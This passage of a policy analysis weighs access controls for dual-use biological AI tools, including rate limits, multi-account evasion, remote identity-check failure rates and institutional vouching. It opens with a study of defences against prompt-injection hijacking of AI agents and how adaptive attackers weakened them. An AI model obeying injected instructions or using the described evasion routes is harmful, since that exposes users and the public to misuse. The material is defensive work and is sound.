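In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) measured both protection and lost usefulness, but for AI agents rather than human users. An agent carries out tasks with software tools, and attackers can hijack it by hiding instructions in a web page or document it reads. RATION keeps running totals of what an agent does during a task, such as how many times it uses a tool or changes data. It compares each total with a threshold, by default the level that 95% of similar past tasks stayed below. An agent that crosses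 a threshold must reconsider its next step, and the threshold then rises by half. RATION blocks an action only if it breaks a definite rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user didn't name.

On the hardest of four sets of tests, RATION cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. When no one was attacking, agents completed 80.4% of their tasks, compared with 80.7% without RATION. A stricter defence, which limited the tools an agent could use, cut successful attacks to 11.2%, but agents then completed only 29% of their tasks. Deciding whether to move down a row in the table above requires the same judgement about whether the extra protection justifies the loss.

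The definite rules prevented more attacks than the running totals did. In one set of tests, the rules cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 5.9%, and the running totals reduced this to 1.4%, while the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In another set, the running totals stopped no further attacks. Applying such totals to scientists' accounts, much as a usage cap does, is therefore plausible but has little evidence behind it. A threshold at the 95th percentile would also flag about one ordinary project in 20. Such a mistake does little harm when an agent only has to reconsider, but it would do a lot if the service suspended a researcher's account.

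### How little is known about uH

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides the closest published figure for the harm at stake. Righetti considered individuals or very small groups who build a virus to start an epidemic. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value the US government uses in cost-benefit studies, that comes to about $100 billion a year.

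This figure corresponds to M × uH for the whole world before any safeguards. A $10 million control would pay for itself if it removed one ten-thousandth of this risk. But the figure covers all AI systems together and assumes abilities that were hypothetical when Righetti wrote. A control on one tool prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't cause with another tool.

The estimate is also very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for total deaths in the scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a factor of about 250. The average death toll depends heavily on a few extreme cases. In most of the sources it is between 1 million and 4.5 million, but it falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are left out.

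Surveys of experts narrow this only a little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The median forecast fell back to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of leading models private and protected the models against misuse, and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. If these estimates are right, the measures would together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but the estimates don't show how much an identity check alone would contribute.

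Better experiments on uplift would help, but their results don't translate directly into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters lowered their risk estimates slightly after the trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help in the laboratory. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in novices' performance, an outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

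A developer can still make some decisions under this much uncertainty. Suppose uH for the tool in the table could be anything from $1 million to $250 million. Registration is worth its cost across almost all of that range, and human review of every project never is. Only the decision about the identity check depends on where uH falls in the range. Cheap controls are easier to justify because the developer doesn't need to know uH precisely.

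### Attackers adapt

The inequality treats d as fixed, but d can fall as attackers learn. When Du and colleagues let attackers tune their attempts against RATION, the success rate in one group of tests rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of the loss came through a component the designers had assumed was trustworthy, and after they protected it the rate fell to 1.2%. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific peer review, notes that skilled people may adapt to a control while ordinary users still bear its burdens. In the model, this would reduce d without changing the right side of the inequality.

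Attackers can also find a substitute for a restricted AI model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long this takes different groups. In the baseline case, the average is about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. These averages are assumed rather than measured, but they imply that 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year. If the same share of attackers in the original example had found one by then, the identity check would do only 39% as much good, and its break-even point would rise from $10 million to about $26 million. The rise would be somewhat smaller if legitimate users had found substitutes too.

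Opportunists have few other routes, so restricting access can hold them back for much longer. This agrees with Sandbrink's expectation that access controls work best against people of moderate skill. A developer should therefore estimate d separately for different kinds of attacker. Any of the four release policies compared in Commey's model can be best, depending on the inputs, so the model doesn't settle whether restriction is better overall.

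Analysts can overstate how well attackers adapt. Stewart and Mueller cite research that found Islamist militants in Spain and the United Kingdom to be unsophisticated, prone to mistakes and slow to learn. A control that an expert could defeat in a day may still stop many of the people who try to get past it.

Clymer and colleagues deal with adaptation by testing safeguards continually and correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, someone publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. The risk takes three months to pass the limit because a novice's project is slow, so correcting the deployment within a month is quick enough. They acknowledge that the one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the argument fails for any harm that someone could cause in a few days with a few answers.

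### Lost research also costs lives

Setting B at $5,000 counts only the time wasted by a wrongful denial. But some of those denied access may be working on vaccines or treatments, and delaying their work could lead to deaths. The identity check in the original example turns away 1,000 legitimate users. If their lost work would have saved an average of one life a year, then at $8.75 million per life, the cost of the check rises from $10 million to $18.75 million.

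Like uH, the average value of B probably depends on rare, extreme cases. Most people denied access would lose a few days, but one might have been close to a drug that thousands of patients need. A developer who counts unlikely catastrophes from misuse but only lost working hours from denied access will choose controls that are too strict.

The two sides of the inequality also affect each other. The people most likely to trigger a biosecurity check include those who study dangerous pathogens to defend against them. In Commey's model, safeguards that slow defenders down reduce the protection they can provide. The National Research Council saw the same danger in lie detector tests, which could weaken national security by driving away the staff who protect it. If a check delays vaccine research, an attack that gets past it will do more damage, so a higher f can also raise H.

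## Rate limits and restrictions on new accounts

Most users never reach a rate limit, so it doesn't inconvenience them. The service counts the requests from each account and refuses or delays any above the cap until a set time has passed. DomainTools' *rate limits*, the documentation for a service that looks up internet domain records, describes the common types. A daily quota resets at midnight. A block quota is a set number of queries that the customer buys in advance and must use before an expiry date. A burst limit may also apply, to stop anyone from using up the whole quota within seconds.

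The unit a rate limit counts matters as much as the size of the cap. Benchling makes software that laboratories use to store and analyse DNA sequences, and some of its functions accept up to 2,000 sequences in a single bulk request, according to its *DNA Sequence API limit changes*. A cap of 100 full requests a day would therefore allow 200,000 sequences. A cap meant to prevent misuse should count whatever an attacker needs in quantity, such as sequences or finished designs.

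Benchling set its limits in October 2024 because looser ones had caused performance problems at busy times. AlphaFold Server, the hosted version of AlphaFold 3, also seems to ration computing power. Its quota is 30 jobs per user per day, according to EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute that teaches a course on the tool. The server opened in May 2024 with a quota of 10, and within days boboviz (2024), a user of a protein-folding forum, wrote that the developers were doubling it because demand was so high. A forum post is weak evidence, but it suggests that the developers based the quota on computing capacity rather than risk, since high demand doesn't make a tool safer.

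### One person with many accounts

If a task needs Q requests and each account may make q requests a day, someone with n accounts can finish it in Q/(n × q) days. With a cap of 100 requests a day per account, a task that needs 3,000 requests takes 30 days with one account and three days with ten. If anyone can open an account with a free email address, the cap will barely slow a determined user.

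*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on how institutions can handle large numbers of AI-assisted submissions, calls caps and identity verification "inseparable". People can evade a cap by opening more accounts if nobody verifies who they are, and verification without a cap does not limit how much each verified person sends.

A service can also make extra accounts less useful by giving new ones a lower cap. Suppose each account may make only 10 requests a day for its first 30 days and 100 a day after that. The 3,000-request task then takes 57 days with one new account and 30 days with ten. The lower cap also makes bans more effective, because a banned user who opens a replacement account starts again at 10 requests a day.

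This rule is weak because accounts age without any effort. A patient attacker can open ten accounts, leave them idle for a month and then finish the task in three days, or buy old accounts from someone else. The cap should therefore depend on more than age. It could rise once the user has passed an identity check, and again after several months of use that fits the work they described. A customer's spending shows that they pay their bills but reveals little about what they are working on, so it is a poor basis for raising limits.

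New-account limits also affect honest newcomers, who in this example get 300 requests in their first month instead of 3,000. Letting them skip the waiting period by verifying their identity would solve this for anyone who can pass the check.

arXiv, a large online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, restricts newcomers in another way. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, Gault (2026) reports, whereas an academic email address had previously been enough. Endorsements are harder to collect in bulk than email addresses. A doctoral student can probably ask a supervisor for one, but a scientist working outside a university may not know anyone to ask.

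### Using volume to decide whom to check

Exceeding a cap can also trigger a closer look instead of a refusal. Carter and Butchello build on their interviewees' idea of monitoring query patterns and suggest that high-volume users could face additional verification. Checking only these users would take far less work than checking everyone.

Most heavy users will be legitimate, so the trigger should lead to a question or an identity check before any suspension. The trigger will miss attackers who need few requests or spread them over several accounts. To find those using several accounts, the service has to look for accounts that share a payment card or network address, or that send parts of what looks like the same project.

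A low cap can hinder this monitoring. If the cap is 100 requests a day and many ordinary users reach it, an attacker who also reaches it does not stand out. To keep volume useful as a signal, a service could start asking users questions at 100 requests and refuse further requests only at 300, or record what users try to do after they reach the cap.

### What slowing a user down achieves

Slowing an attacker with a cap does not make them more likely to be caught, because it does not make any single request more suspicious. If a classifier flags one in every 1,000 of an attacker's requests, the chance of at least one flag over 3,000 requests is about 95%, whether the attacker takes three days or thirty.

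A daily cap helps after an account is flagged, by limiting how many more answers the attacker can collect before a reviewer acts. That limit is the cap multiplied by the review delay in days, so a cap of 100 requests and a delay of five days allow 500 more answers. If the first flag comes after 1,000 requests, the average for this classifier, a user with one account will have 1,500 answers when the reviewer acts, half of what the task needs. A user with ten accounts will have all the answers needed on the third day, before the review. Even if the reviewer acted promptly, suspending only the flagged account would leave the other nine active.

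Cutting the cap from 100 to 50 therefore has the same effect on this quantity as cutting the review delay from five days to two and a half. A lower cap burdens every user who needs the volume, while faster review requires the company to pay for more staff. If a service has no reviewers, a cap does little except delay attackers. The delay has some value because some attackers give up and the developer may improve its safeguards in the meantime.

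### A cap far above legitimate use

SecureDNA, a free system that DNA synthesis companies can use to screen orders, has a rate limit designed to prevent misuse. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes how the system works. The company's software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces, scrambles them using a secret key held by separate "keyservers", and compares the results with a list of hazardous sequences scrambled in the same way. This process doesn't require disclosing the customer's order or the list.

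Someone could still try to reconstruct the list by submitting every possible sequence and noting which ones match. To prevent this, the keyservers process requests no faster than the world could plausibly be making DNA. In an early design page, the Secure DNA Project expected the number of possible sequences to be more than a billion times the number of queries that global DNA synthesis would need over a decade. So even if an attacker used that entire capacity, they would discover only a tiny fraction of the list.

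This cap barely burdens honest customers. They need far fewer queries than an attacker would, so the limit can be set between the two, and screening a typical order takes less time than loading most web pages. The cap applies to each certificate, which an attacker cannot freely create because each synthesis company and each DNA-making machine needs its own. SecureDNA records how many hazards each certificate's orders match and can look for patterns that suggest someone is probing the list.

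Legitimate work can also produce suspicious patterns. When Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million base pairs of past orders, many of the sequences it would have denied seemed to come from customers who each ordered numerous variants of a single gene. Biologists routinely do this to learn what each part of a gene does, so a rule that treated repeated matches as an attack would often be wrong.

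The cap is much weaker against an attacker who can guess what is on the list, because checking for one known virus takes only a few queries, which no workable cap would prevent. The design page therefore proposes adding decoys, sequences that could plausibly be dangerous but are not of real concern, so that a match reveals little. Growth in legitimate demand is another threat. If people began storing computer files in DNA on a large scale, synthesis could far exceed what the system was built to screen. The Secure DNA Project suggests that machines used for storage should be unable to make biologically relevant sequences.

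Honest and malicious uses of an AI model rarely differ so much in the number of predictions they need. A vaccine team may need thousands, while someone with a harmful aim may need only a few good ones.

### How users respond to a cap

Naito models a patent office, court or journal that has to review whatever people submit. The workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes to review. Review becomes superficial once the workload exceeds the reviewers' available time. Hiring adds reviewer time at a roughly steady pace, but AI can make the workload grow exponentially, so steady hiring eventually falls behind. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the problem by only 2.6 years.

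A cap on submissions per person stops V from growing indefinitely but does not limit L. People who are allowed fewer submissions have a reason to put more into each one, and AI makes that easy. Naito cites the European Patent Office, which in 2008 began charging for extra claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. Applicants then made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

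In a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumed values, a cap alone did worse than adding reviewers in 55% of cases and better in 16%. Combining the cap with a score that made long and complex submissions harder to enter did better than adding reviewers in 91% of cases, and typically postponed overload by three years. If L stayed constant, a cap prevented overload for all 30 simulated years.

These results depend heavily on guesses. Naito assumes that running a cap takes resources away from hiring, which is partly why the cap alone performs so badly. No institution has used the complexity score. The model also concerns overworked reviewers, not dangerous knowledge. Still, its central mechanism probably applies to AI services. A user limited to 100 requests a day can ask ten things in each, so a cap on requests could give reviewers fewer but much longer conversations to read.

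arXiv provides a real case, though from outside dual-use work. On 1 October 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 to 40,363, and those in September alone had led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Moderators had previously restricted unusually prolific authors at their own discretion. According to Gault, arXiv officials blamed a small share of authors for taking up much of the volunteer moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

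Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. The total can keep rising because the cap applies to each person. If 21,076 people submitted two papers each, they would reach October's figure. The cap also counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit.

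The record shows that the total number of papers can stay uncapped even when each author's submissions are limited. The cap may still have had an effect, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and one month is too short to judge. The total also can't be used to tell whether moderators now spend less time on the most prolific authors, and reducing that time was a large part of the cap's purpose.

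The lesson for dual-use tools is narrower still, because arXiv's problem is total volume, whereas a developer worried about weapons cares how much one malicious person can obtain. A cap could limit that even while overall use grows. Telescoper's point about taking turns does apply, however. Colleagues who share a project can share their quotas, and an identity check won't prevent this because every account belongs to a real person.

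### Who loses time

Rate limits most affect researchers whose methods depend on volume. At 30 jobs a day, one person would need 100 days to predict 3,000 protein structures with AlphaFold Server. A laboratory with ten members could finish in 10 days, so a cap per person favours large groups over scientists who work alone. Academic users can also apply for AlphaFold 3's weights and run as many jobs as their own computers allow. With a riskier tool, a tight cap would weaken security by pushing the heaviest users towards copies that the developer cannot monitor.

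EMBL-EBI mentions weekly or monthly quotas as a possible alternative. These suit laboratory work, which often comes in bursts. A monthly quota of 900 jobs has the same total as 30 a day, but a researcher or an attacker could run them all in one afternoon. If a reviewer takes five days to act, the daily quota limits an attacker to 150 results in that time, while the monthly quota could allow all 900. A developer could reasonably offer monthly quotas for low-risk tools, but restrict them to already verified users for riskier ones.

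AI agents make it harder to set the right limit. Avasthi (2026) criticizes arXiv's cap, arguing that scientists who use agents and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Avasthi also argues that arXiv bases the pace of publication on its moderators' time rather than on how much science is being done. Rejected papers count towards the limit too. The complaint is stronger for a research tool than for an archive, because a scientist can post a third paper elsewhere or wait until next month, but an agent that runs out of requests halfway through an analysis has to stop.

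*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should have the same access rights as the person it works for. Websites would limit agents' request rates instead of blocking them, and each agent would declare whom it represents. For a scientific service, this implies one quota per scientist, shared by all of that scientist's agents. If each agent had its own quota, anyone could multiply their allowance by starting more agents, just as they could by opening more accounts. The service would need proof of each declaration, since an attacker's agent could name anybody. The shared quota would also have to be larger than a person working by hand could use, which reduces the protection it offers.

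### When one answer is enough

A cap is useless when Q is 1 in the formula for the time a task takes, because any cap that lets people use the service at all lets the attacker finish on the first day. This would be the case if an attacker lacked only a single protocol or design. Lowering the cap would then burden legitimate users without stopping the attacker, so the developer would have to rely on refusing the request or checking the user's identity. Caps work much better against harms that require many requests, such as reconstructing a hazard list or refining a design over hundreds of rounds.

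A rate limit can slow even an attacker who needs only one answer if the service usually refuses the dangerous request, because the attacker may have to make many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past the classifier, success takes 1,000 attempts on average, or 10 days at 100 a day. A separate cap of five blocked requests a day would stretch this to 200 days, and most users would never notice it. Biologists whose legitimate questions often set off the classifier would be the most likely to notice, so verified researchers would need a higher cap.

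## Identity checks and institutional vouching: standards and tests

Giving verified researchers a higher cap or other privileges makes sense only if the verification works. A service can ask for anything from a working email address to a grant document, and each check establishes a different fact about the applicant.

Carter and Butchello match most of these checks to their four risk levels, and each level adds its own checks to those of the levels below it. The hardware key in the last row of the table comes from the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels.

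| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address or phone number | The applicant controls that address or number | Who the applicant is | Level 2 |
| Institutional email address or other sign of affiliation | An institution or relevant group knows the applicant | What the applicant does there | Level 2 |
| Government identity document | The applicant's name and face | Their profession and purpose | Level 3 |
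| Phone or video call | The applicant can answer questions about themselves and their work | Whether the answers are true | Level 3 |
| Publications, conference talks or an ORCID record | Someone of that name does research | Whether the applicant is that person | Level 3 |
| Grant documents, or a colleague who knows the plans | The project exists and other people know about it | Whether the applicant will keep to it | Level 4 |
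| Hardware security key at each login | The person logging in has the account holder's key | What they intend to do | BDL-2 and above |

ORCID is a free registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifying number. An ORCID record, like a list of publications, is public, so an applicant could present someone else's. It is weak evidence about the applicant until the service has also confirmed the applicant's name. The identity document confirms the name but not any scientific background, so Level 3 needs both kinds of check.

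Carter and Butchello give developers some choice within each level. At level 3, for example, a developer can either call the applicant or inspect a document. An applicant with no publications can instead offer a "reasonable explanation" of their place in the scientific community. This gives people at little-known institutions a way to qualify, but the developer's staff have to decide which explanations are reasonable.

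### Proving identity once and logging in every time

An identity check at registration doesn't show who is using the account six months later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore treats identity proofing (the check at registration) separately from authentication (the check at each login). Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets three levels of identity proofing for federal agencies and other organisations that choose to follow it. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* lists the evidence required for the lower two, and its *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets three matching levels for logins.

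| Level | Identity proofing at registration | Authentication at login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of identity evidence, with the details checked against a reliable source | A password is enough, and the user should log in again at least every 30 days |
| 2 | Two pieces of evidence, or one that carries a digital signature, plus proof that they belong to the applicant | Two factors, such as a password and a code, with a new login every 24 hours |
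| 3 | An on-site session with a trained agent, who also records a fingerprint, face or other biometric | A key that nobody can copy out of its hardware, plus a password or biometric, with a new login every 12 hours |

At identity level 2, an applicant can prove that a document is theirs in several ways. Software or a staff member can compare the applicant's face with the photograph, or the applicant can return a code mailed to an address taken from the document. Mail is slow but helps people without a good camera or internet connection. NIST considers it a reasonable deterrent to large-scale fraud, though a relative could intercept the letter.

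An organisation chooses a level by following the five steps in NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*. It first describes the service and its groups of users, then rates how much harm an intruder could do by getting in as a member of each group. The rating must include harm to people who never use the service. In NIST's example, an intruder who hijacks a technician's account at a water treatment plant could harm everyone who drinks the water. The rating (low, moderate or high) determines the starting level for both identity proofing and logins. The organisation then adjusts these levels for privacy, ease of use and current threats, and keeps measuring how well they work.

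This method suits an AI service that gives users different levels of access. Members of the public who use a restricted chatbot might need no identity proofing, since an intruder in one of their accounts would gain only what anyone could get by registering. An approved virologist's account is much more valuable to an intruder because the service has lifted some restrictions for it. If only a password protects that account, anyone who steals the password gets the virologist's access without passing the same checks. The table of checks in Carter and Butchello's framework doesn't cover logins, which is a gap at levels 3 and 4.

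NIST's method rates the harm an intruder could do, not the harm a genuine user could do on purpose, and NIST's guidelines don't cover decisions about who is suitable or entitled to use a service. For a tool that designs dangerous viruses, the method would probably lead to an on-site identity check and a hardware key, but nobody would ask why the applicant wanted the tool. Carter and Butchello's level 4 requires evidence of a specific project, but a developer could establish the applicant's identity with a phone call, which wouldn't satisfy even NIST's level 1. A developer of a truly dangerous tool should combine NIST's stricter identity checks with level 4's requirement for evidence of a specific project.

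### How often document and face checks fail

Most services will verify people remotely, since few scientists live near an office that could check them in person. Software usually inspects a picture of the applicant's identity document for signs of forgery, compares their face with the photograph on it, and tests for "liveness", meaning that a living person rather than a picture or mask is in front of the camera.

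The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems for all three parts in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. The table compares NIST's limits on wrongful acceptance with the number of systems that met the department's own minimum standard.

| Part of the check | NIST's limit on wrongful acceptance | Systems that met the department's minimum standard for wrongful acceptance |
|---|---|---|
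| Document inspection | 10% of fraudulent documents | 2 of 7 |
| Liveness | Less than 7% of fakes | 4 of 18 |
| Face matching | 1 in 10,000 impostors | 7 of 16, when the impostor was demographically similar to the real person |

Document inspection did worst, according to *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, from the trade news site Biometric Update. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones. The genuine documents came from Maryland and California. A service for scientists around the world would have to recognise many more kinds of document, and may well do worse.

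Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best system that required no action from the user missed 1.7% of the fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people. One system that gave users instructions caught every fake but rejected about 6% of real people.

Face matching is the most mature of the three. Ten of the 16 systems met all the department's minimum standards, though three failed to recognise the right person more than half the time. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the real person. Even then, a good system made few false matches. The company Shufti counted 50 in 250,000 such attempts, or one in 5,000.

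A good face match can't make up for a poor document inspection, because it confirms only that the applicant looks like the photograph. It protects well against someone using another person's passport, but not against someone using a forged one. A scientific service that checks identity remotely therefore relies on document inspection, the weakest part of the check, to stop people from opening accounts under false names.

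Synthetic faces are a newer threat to both live video calls and automated face checks. NIST (2025) added controls on forged media to its guidelines in their first major revision since 2017. According to NIST, every kind of remote identity proofing is vulnerable to forged images and video in some way. Liveness checks make these attacks harder but can't stop all of them. A low error rate in a liveness test is therefore weak evidence of protection against synthetic video, particularly when a forger can send the video directly to the service without using a camera.

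NIST sets maximum error rates for document inspection, liveness and face matching, but none for detecting forged media. Companies that provide identity checks must test their detection software, record how often it misses a forgery, and share the figures with client organisations that ask. A developer that relies on video calls should ask for these figures. It could also prefer passports with a chip, because software can verify the chip's digital signature without judging an image, or combine the video call with a code sent by post.

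NIST allows document inspection to reject up to 10% of genuine documents and face matching to reject up to 1% of genuine people. The department's minimum standard for liveness checks allows them to reject up to 5%. If the errors are independent, a system that combines all three checks at these limits would reject about 15% of honest applicants on their first attempt.

In the earlier example of a tool with 100,000 users, the identity check cost $10 million because it wrongly turned away 1% of them. If it wrongly turned away 15% and they could not appeal, it would cost $80 million. If staff could reverse nine out of ten of those rejections, the cost would fall to $12.5 million plus the cost of the staff. A good appeals process can matter more than a slightly better scanner.

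NIST recommends two options for applicants who can't pass the standard identity check. A "trusted referee" is a trained person who can approve an applicant whose documents are missing or don't match, for example after a change of name. An "applicant reference" is someone who knows the applicant and confirms facts about them, as a department head could for a visiting student from abroad. The reference helps establish who the student is but takes no responsibility for what the student does later.

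### Know Your Scientist: making institutions responsible

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) calls for institutions to take on that responsibility. Its proposal for biological AI tools has three tiers.

The first is institutional vouching, in which a researcher applies for access through their university, company, hospital or government laboratory instead of directly to the tool's host. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and job, and vouches for the proposed use. It also checks that the researcher isn't on a government list of sanctioned people or terrorist organisations and has no conviction under biological weapons laws. The host decides which institutions to trust. For a riskier tool, it might accept only those with a biosafety committee and a good record.

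The second layer is output screening, in which software compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and tries to predict the sequence's function. If an output looks worrying and doesn't fit the user's declared purpose, the host can freeze it until someone reviews it. For example, a researcher developing influenza vaccines will naturally generate sequences that resemble influenza proteins, and a reviewer would let the work continue. The same sequences would be much stranger from someone who said they were studying mitochondria.

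The third layer monitors behaviour over time for repeated flags or patterns of use that don't fit the stated research. No single event leads to a penalty. When accumulated signals cross a threshold, a person must review the case before the host suspends the account.

Feldman and colleagues favour checking users because they think content filters are a poor fit for biology. Users can get around keyword filters. Comparison with known pathogens misses new designs, which resemble nothing on the list. The remaining option is to predict from a sequence whether it would be toxic or cause disease, which current software can't do reliably. Feldman and colleagues therefore use screening to decide when a person should look more closely, rather than to judge who is dangerous.

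This is a good argument against relying on filters alone, but it also weakens the second and third layers of the proposal. If the software can't recognise that a new design is dangerous, it won't flag the design, whoever the user is. The monitoring partly depends on those flags, so it may miss the design too. In that case, only the institution's original judgement protects the tool. The argument also concerns sequences, and applies less well to a chatbot, whose written answers may be easier for a classifier to assess.

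Penalties are meant to make institutions careful about whom they vouch for. A user who lies about their work loses access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users, or ignores misconduct, can lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would share a list of banned people and institutions to keep them from moving to another platform.

Penalising the whole institution would give it a strong reason to vet applicants, but also a reason to keep quiet about any misuse it discovered. A university with 2,000 honest users has a lot to lose by reporting one dishonest user. Hosts could reduce this problem by promising not to penalise institutions that report promptly. With the shared list, one host's mistake could shut a researcher out everywhere, so appeals need to be fast, but Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review deadlines to each host.

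People without an affiliation, such as visiting scholars and independent researchers, could ask an institution to sponsor them. The sponsor would submit the request, vet the person and the project, and oversee the work, and it would risk its own standing if anything went wrong. This would probably work for someone who already collaborates with a university.

Feldman and colleagues add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. It would usually be a weak sign, because an institution gains little from sponsoring an outsider and takes the blame if the outsider misuses the tool. If institutions refused 90% of malicious outsiders and 60% of honest ones, for example, a refusal would multiply the odds that a person was malicious by only 1.5. If one outsider in 10,000 was malicious, the chance after a refusal would be about one in 6,700. A host should treat a refusal as missing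 evidence and let the applicant supply project documents and stronger proof of identity directly.

The proposal would also require vouching in cases where Carter and Butchello would require nothing, such as using a level 2 tool through an API. Feldman and colleagues would accept a wider range of institutions for lower-risk tools, but a researcher would still need one to vouch for them. Feldman and colleagues name AlphaFold Server among the services that could adopt their system. They expect little friction because scientists already seek approval for grants and laboratory work, but they don't measure how much friction there would be.

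The paper acknowledges that its system can't control models that people run on their own computers, and that a government could set up a fake institution to vouch for its agents. The system also can't fully deal with insiders, since a scientist with a real university job may still misuse a tool. AI companies have already banned some users with genuine affiliations.

### What banking rules suggest about cost and effect

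Know Your Scientist is modeled on the rules against money laundering. Banks apply know-your-customer checks, refuse people on sanctions lists and can share information about suspects. Software flags odd transactions, and people investigate them. Feldman and colleagues argue that identity checks and monitoring depend on each other. A bank needs monitoring to notice when a verified customer gradually turns to crime, and it needs verified identities to know whom to hold responsible.

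They also point out that payment systems handle huge volumes despite these checks. That is fair evidence that an industry can work under such rules, but it doesn't show that the rules reduce crime.

Research on whether anti-money-laundering rules work is discouraging. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than 100 times as much as the authorities recover from criminals. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, found that governments had made little effort to evaluate whether the rules achieve their goals.

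Pol's comparison probably understates the benefit, because recovered money doesn't reflect crimes that people never attempted for fear of getting caught. Access controls for biology have the same problem, but worse. Banks see many confirmed cases of fraud each year and can use them to improve their alerts. The host of a biological tool may never see a confirmed attempt to make a weapon, so it will struggle to learn which patterns matter. The host also can't take back an answer it has given, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze money before it leaves.

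In other ways, a scientific host has an easier job than a bank. A bank may have millions of customers with nothing in common, while a specialised tool might have a few thousand users, most of whom have an employer or colleagues who know their work. At that scale, it is practical for the host to phone a user's head of department. Banks' experience supports combining identity checks with monitoring, but it gives no reason to expect the combination to be cheap and little evidence of how much misuse it would prevent.

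### Customer checks at DNA synthesis companies

DNA synthesis companies are a closer precedent than banks, and Carter and Butchello based their table of checks on the companies' practices. If an order resembles no pathogen or toxin, good practice is to check that the customer has an institutional affiliation, much as at level 2. If it does resemble one, companies often go beyond level 4. They may ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate, and for signed approval from its biosafety officer, who oversees the safe handling of hazardous organisms.

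The company starts the strict customer check only after it recognises the sequence as a possible hazard. If the software misses the hazard, the customer gets only the basic check, no matter how skilled the staff are at the strict one.

For *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them. The test is now more than two years old and shouldn't be taken to represent current practice. It also can't show how well the strict customer check works when a company uses it, because a company that doesn't recognise what has been ordered has no reason to start one. But it shows that a rule requiring companies to verify customers may have little effect if they miss the orders that should trigger it.

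Several developers have since updated their screening software, after researchers led by Microsoft tested whether it could recognise hazardous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science put the study's sensitive data under tiered access so that the work could be published.

The law has changed more slowly. Feldman and colleagues describe a 2024 US framework that told synthesis companies to screen orders and verify customers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for making both mandatory, with enforcement through federal research funding. But the plan does not create a legal duty, and without a binding verification regime, a customer whom a careful company turns away may find a less careful one.

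Feldman and colleagues use the same precedent to argue that if society verifies the people who order dangerous DNA, it should also verify the people who use AI to design it. Having checks at both points would help if either check fails. But the check on design should be less strict, because far more people have an innocent reason to explore designs than to order pathogen DNA.

### Permission for named pathogens

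Most of these checks end in a single decision that verifies the person for everything the tool can do. SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, gives narrower permission through exemption certificates, which name the pathogens that a particular laboratory may work with. If an order matches the hazard list, the system can allow it when the certificate covers that pathogen and deny it otherwise.

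A laboratory with permission for one influenza strain can therefore order the DNA it needs without justifying each order, but it cannot use the certificate to order smallpox DNA. This limits the damage if someone steals the certificate or the holder turns out to be dishonest. Biosafety officers are also qualified to confirm which organisms a laboratory has approval to handle, and can do so much more confidently than they can judge whether a colleague is trustworthy.

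An AI service could similarly give an influenza researcher detailed answers about influenza while keeping its other restrictions in place. Wybitul's scheme, which matches credentials to restricted subjects, could work this way. For a researcher who studies one virus, the service would have to verify less, and a mistake would reveal less information.

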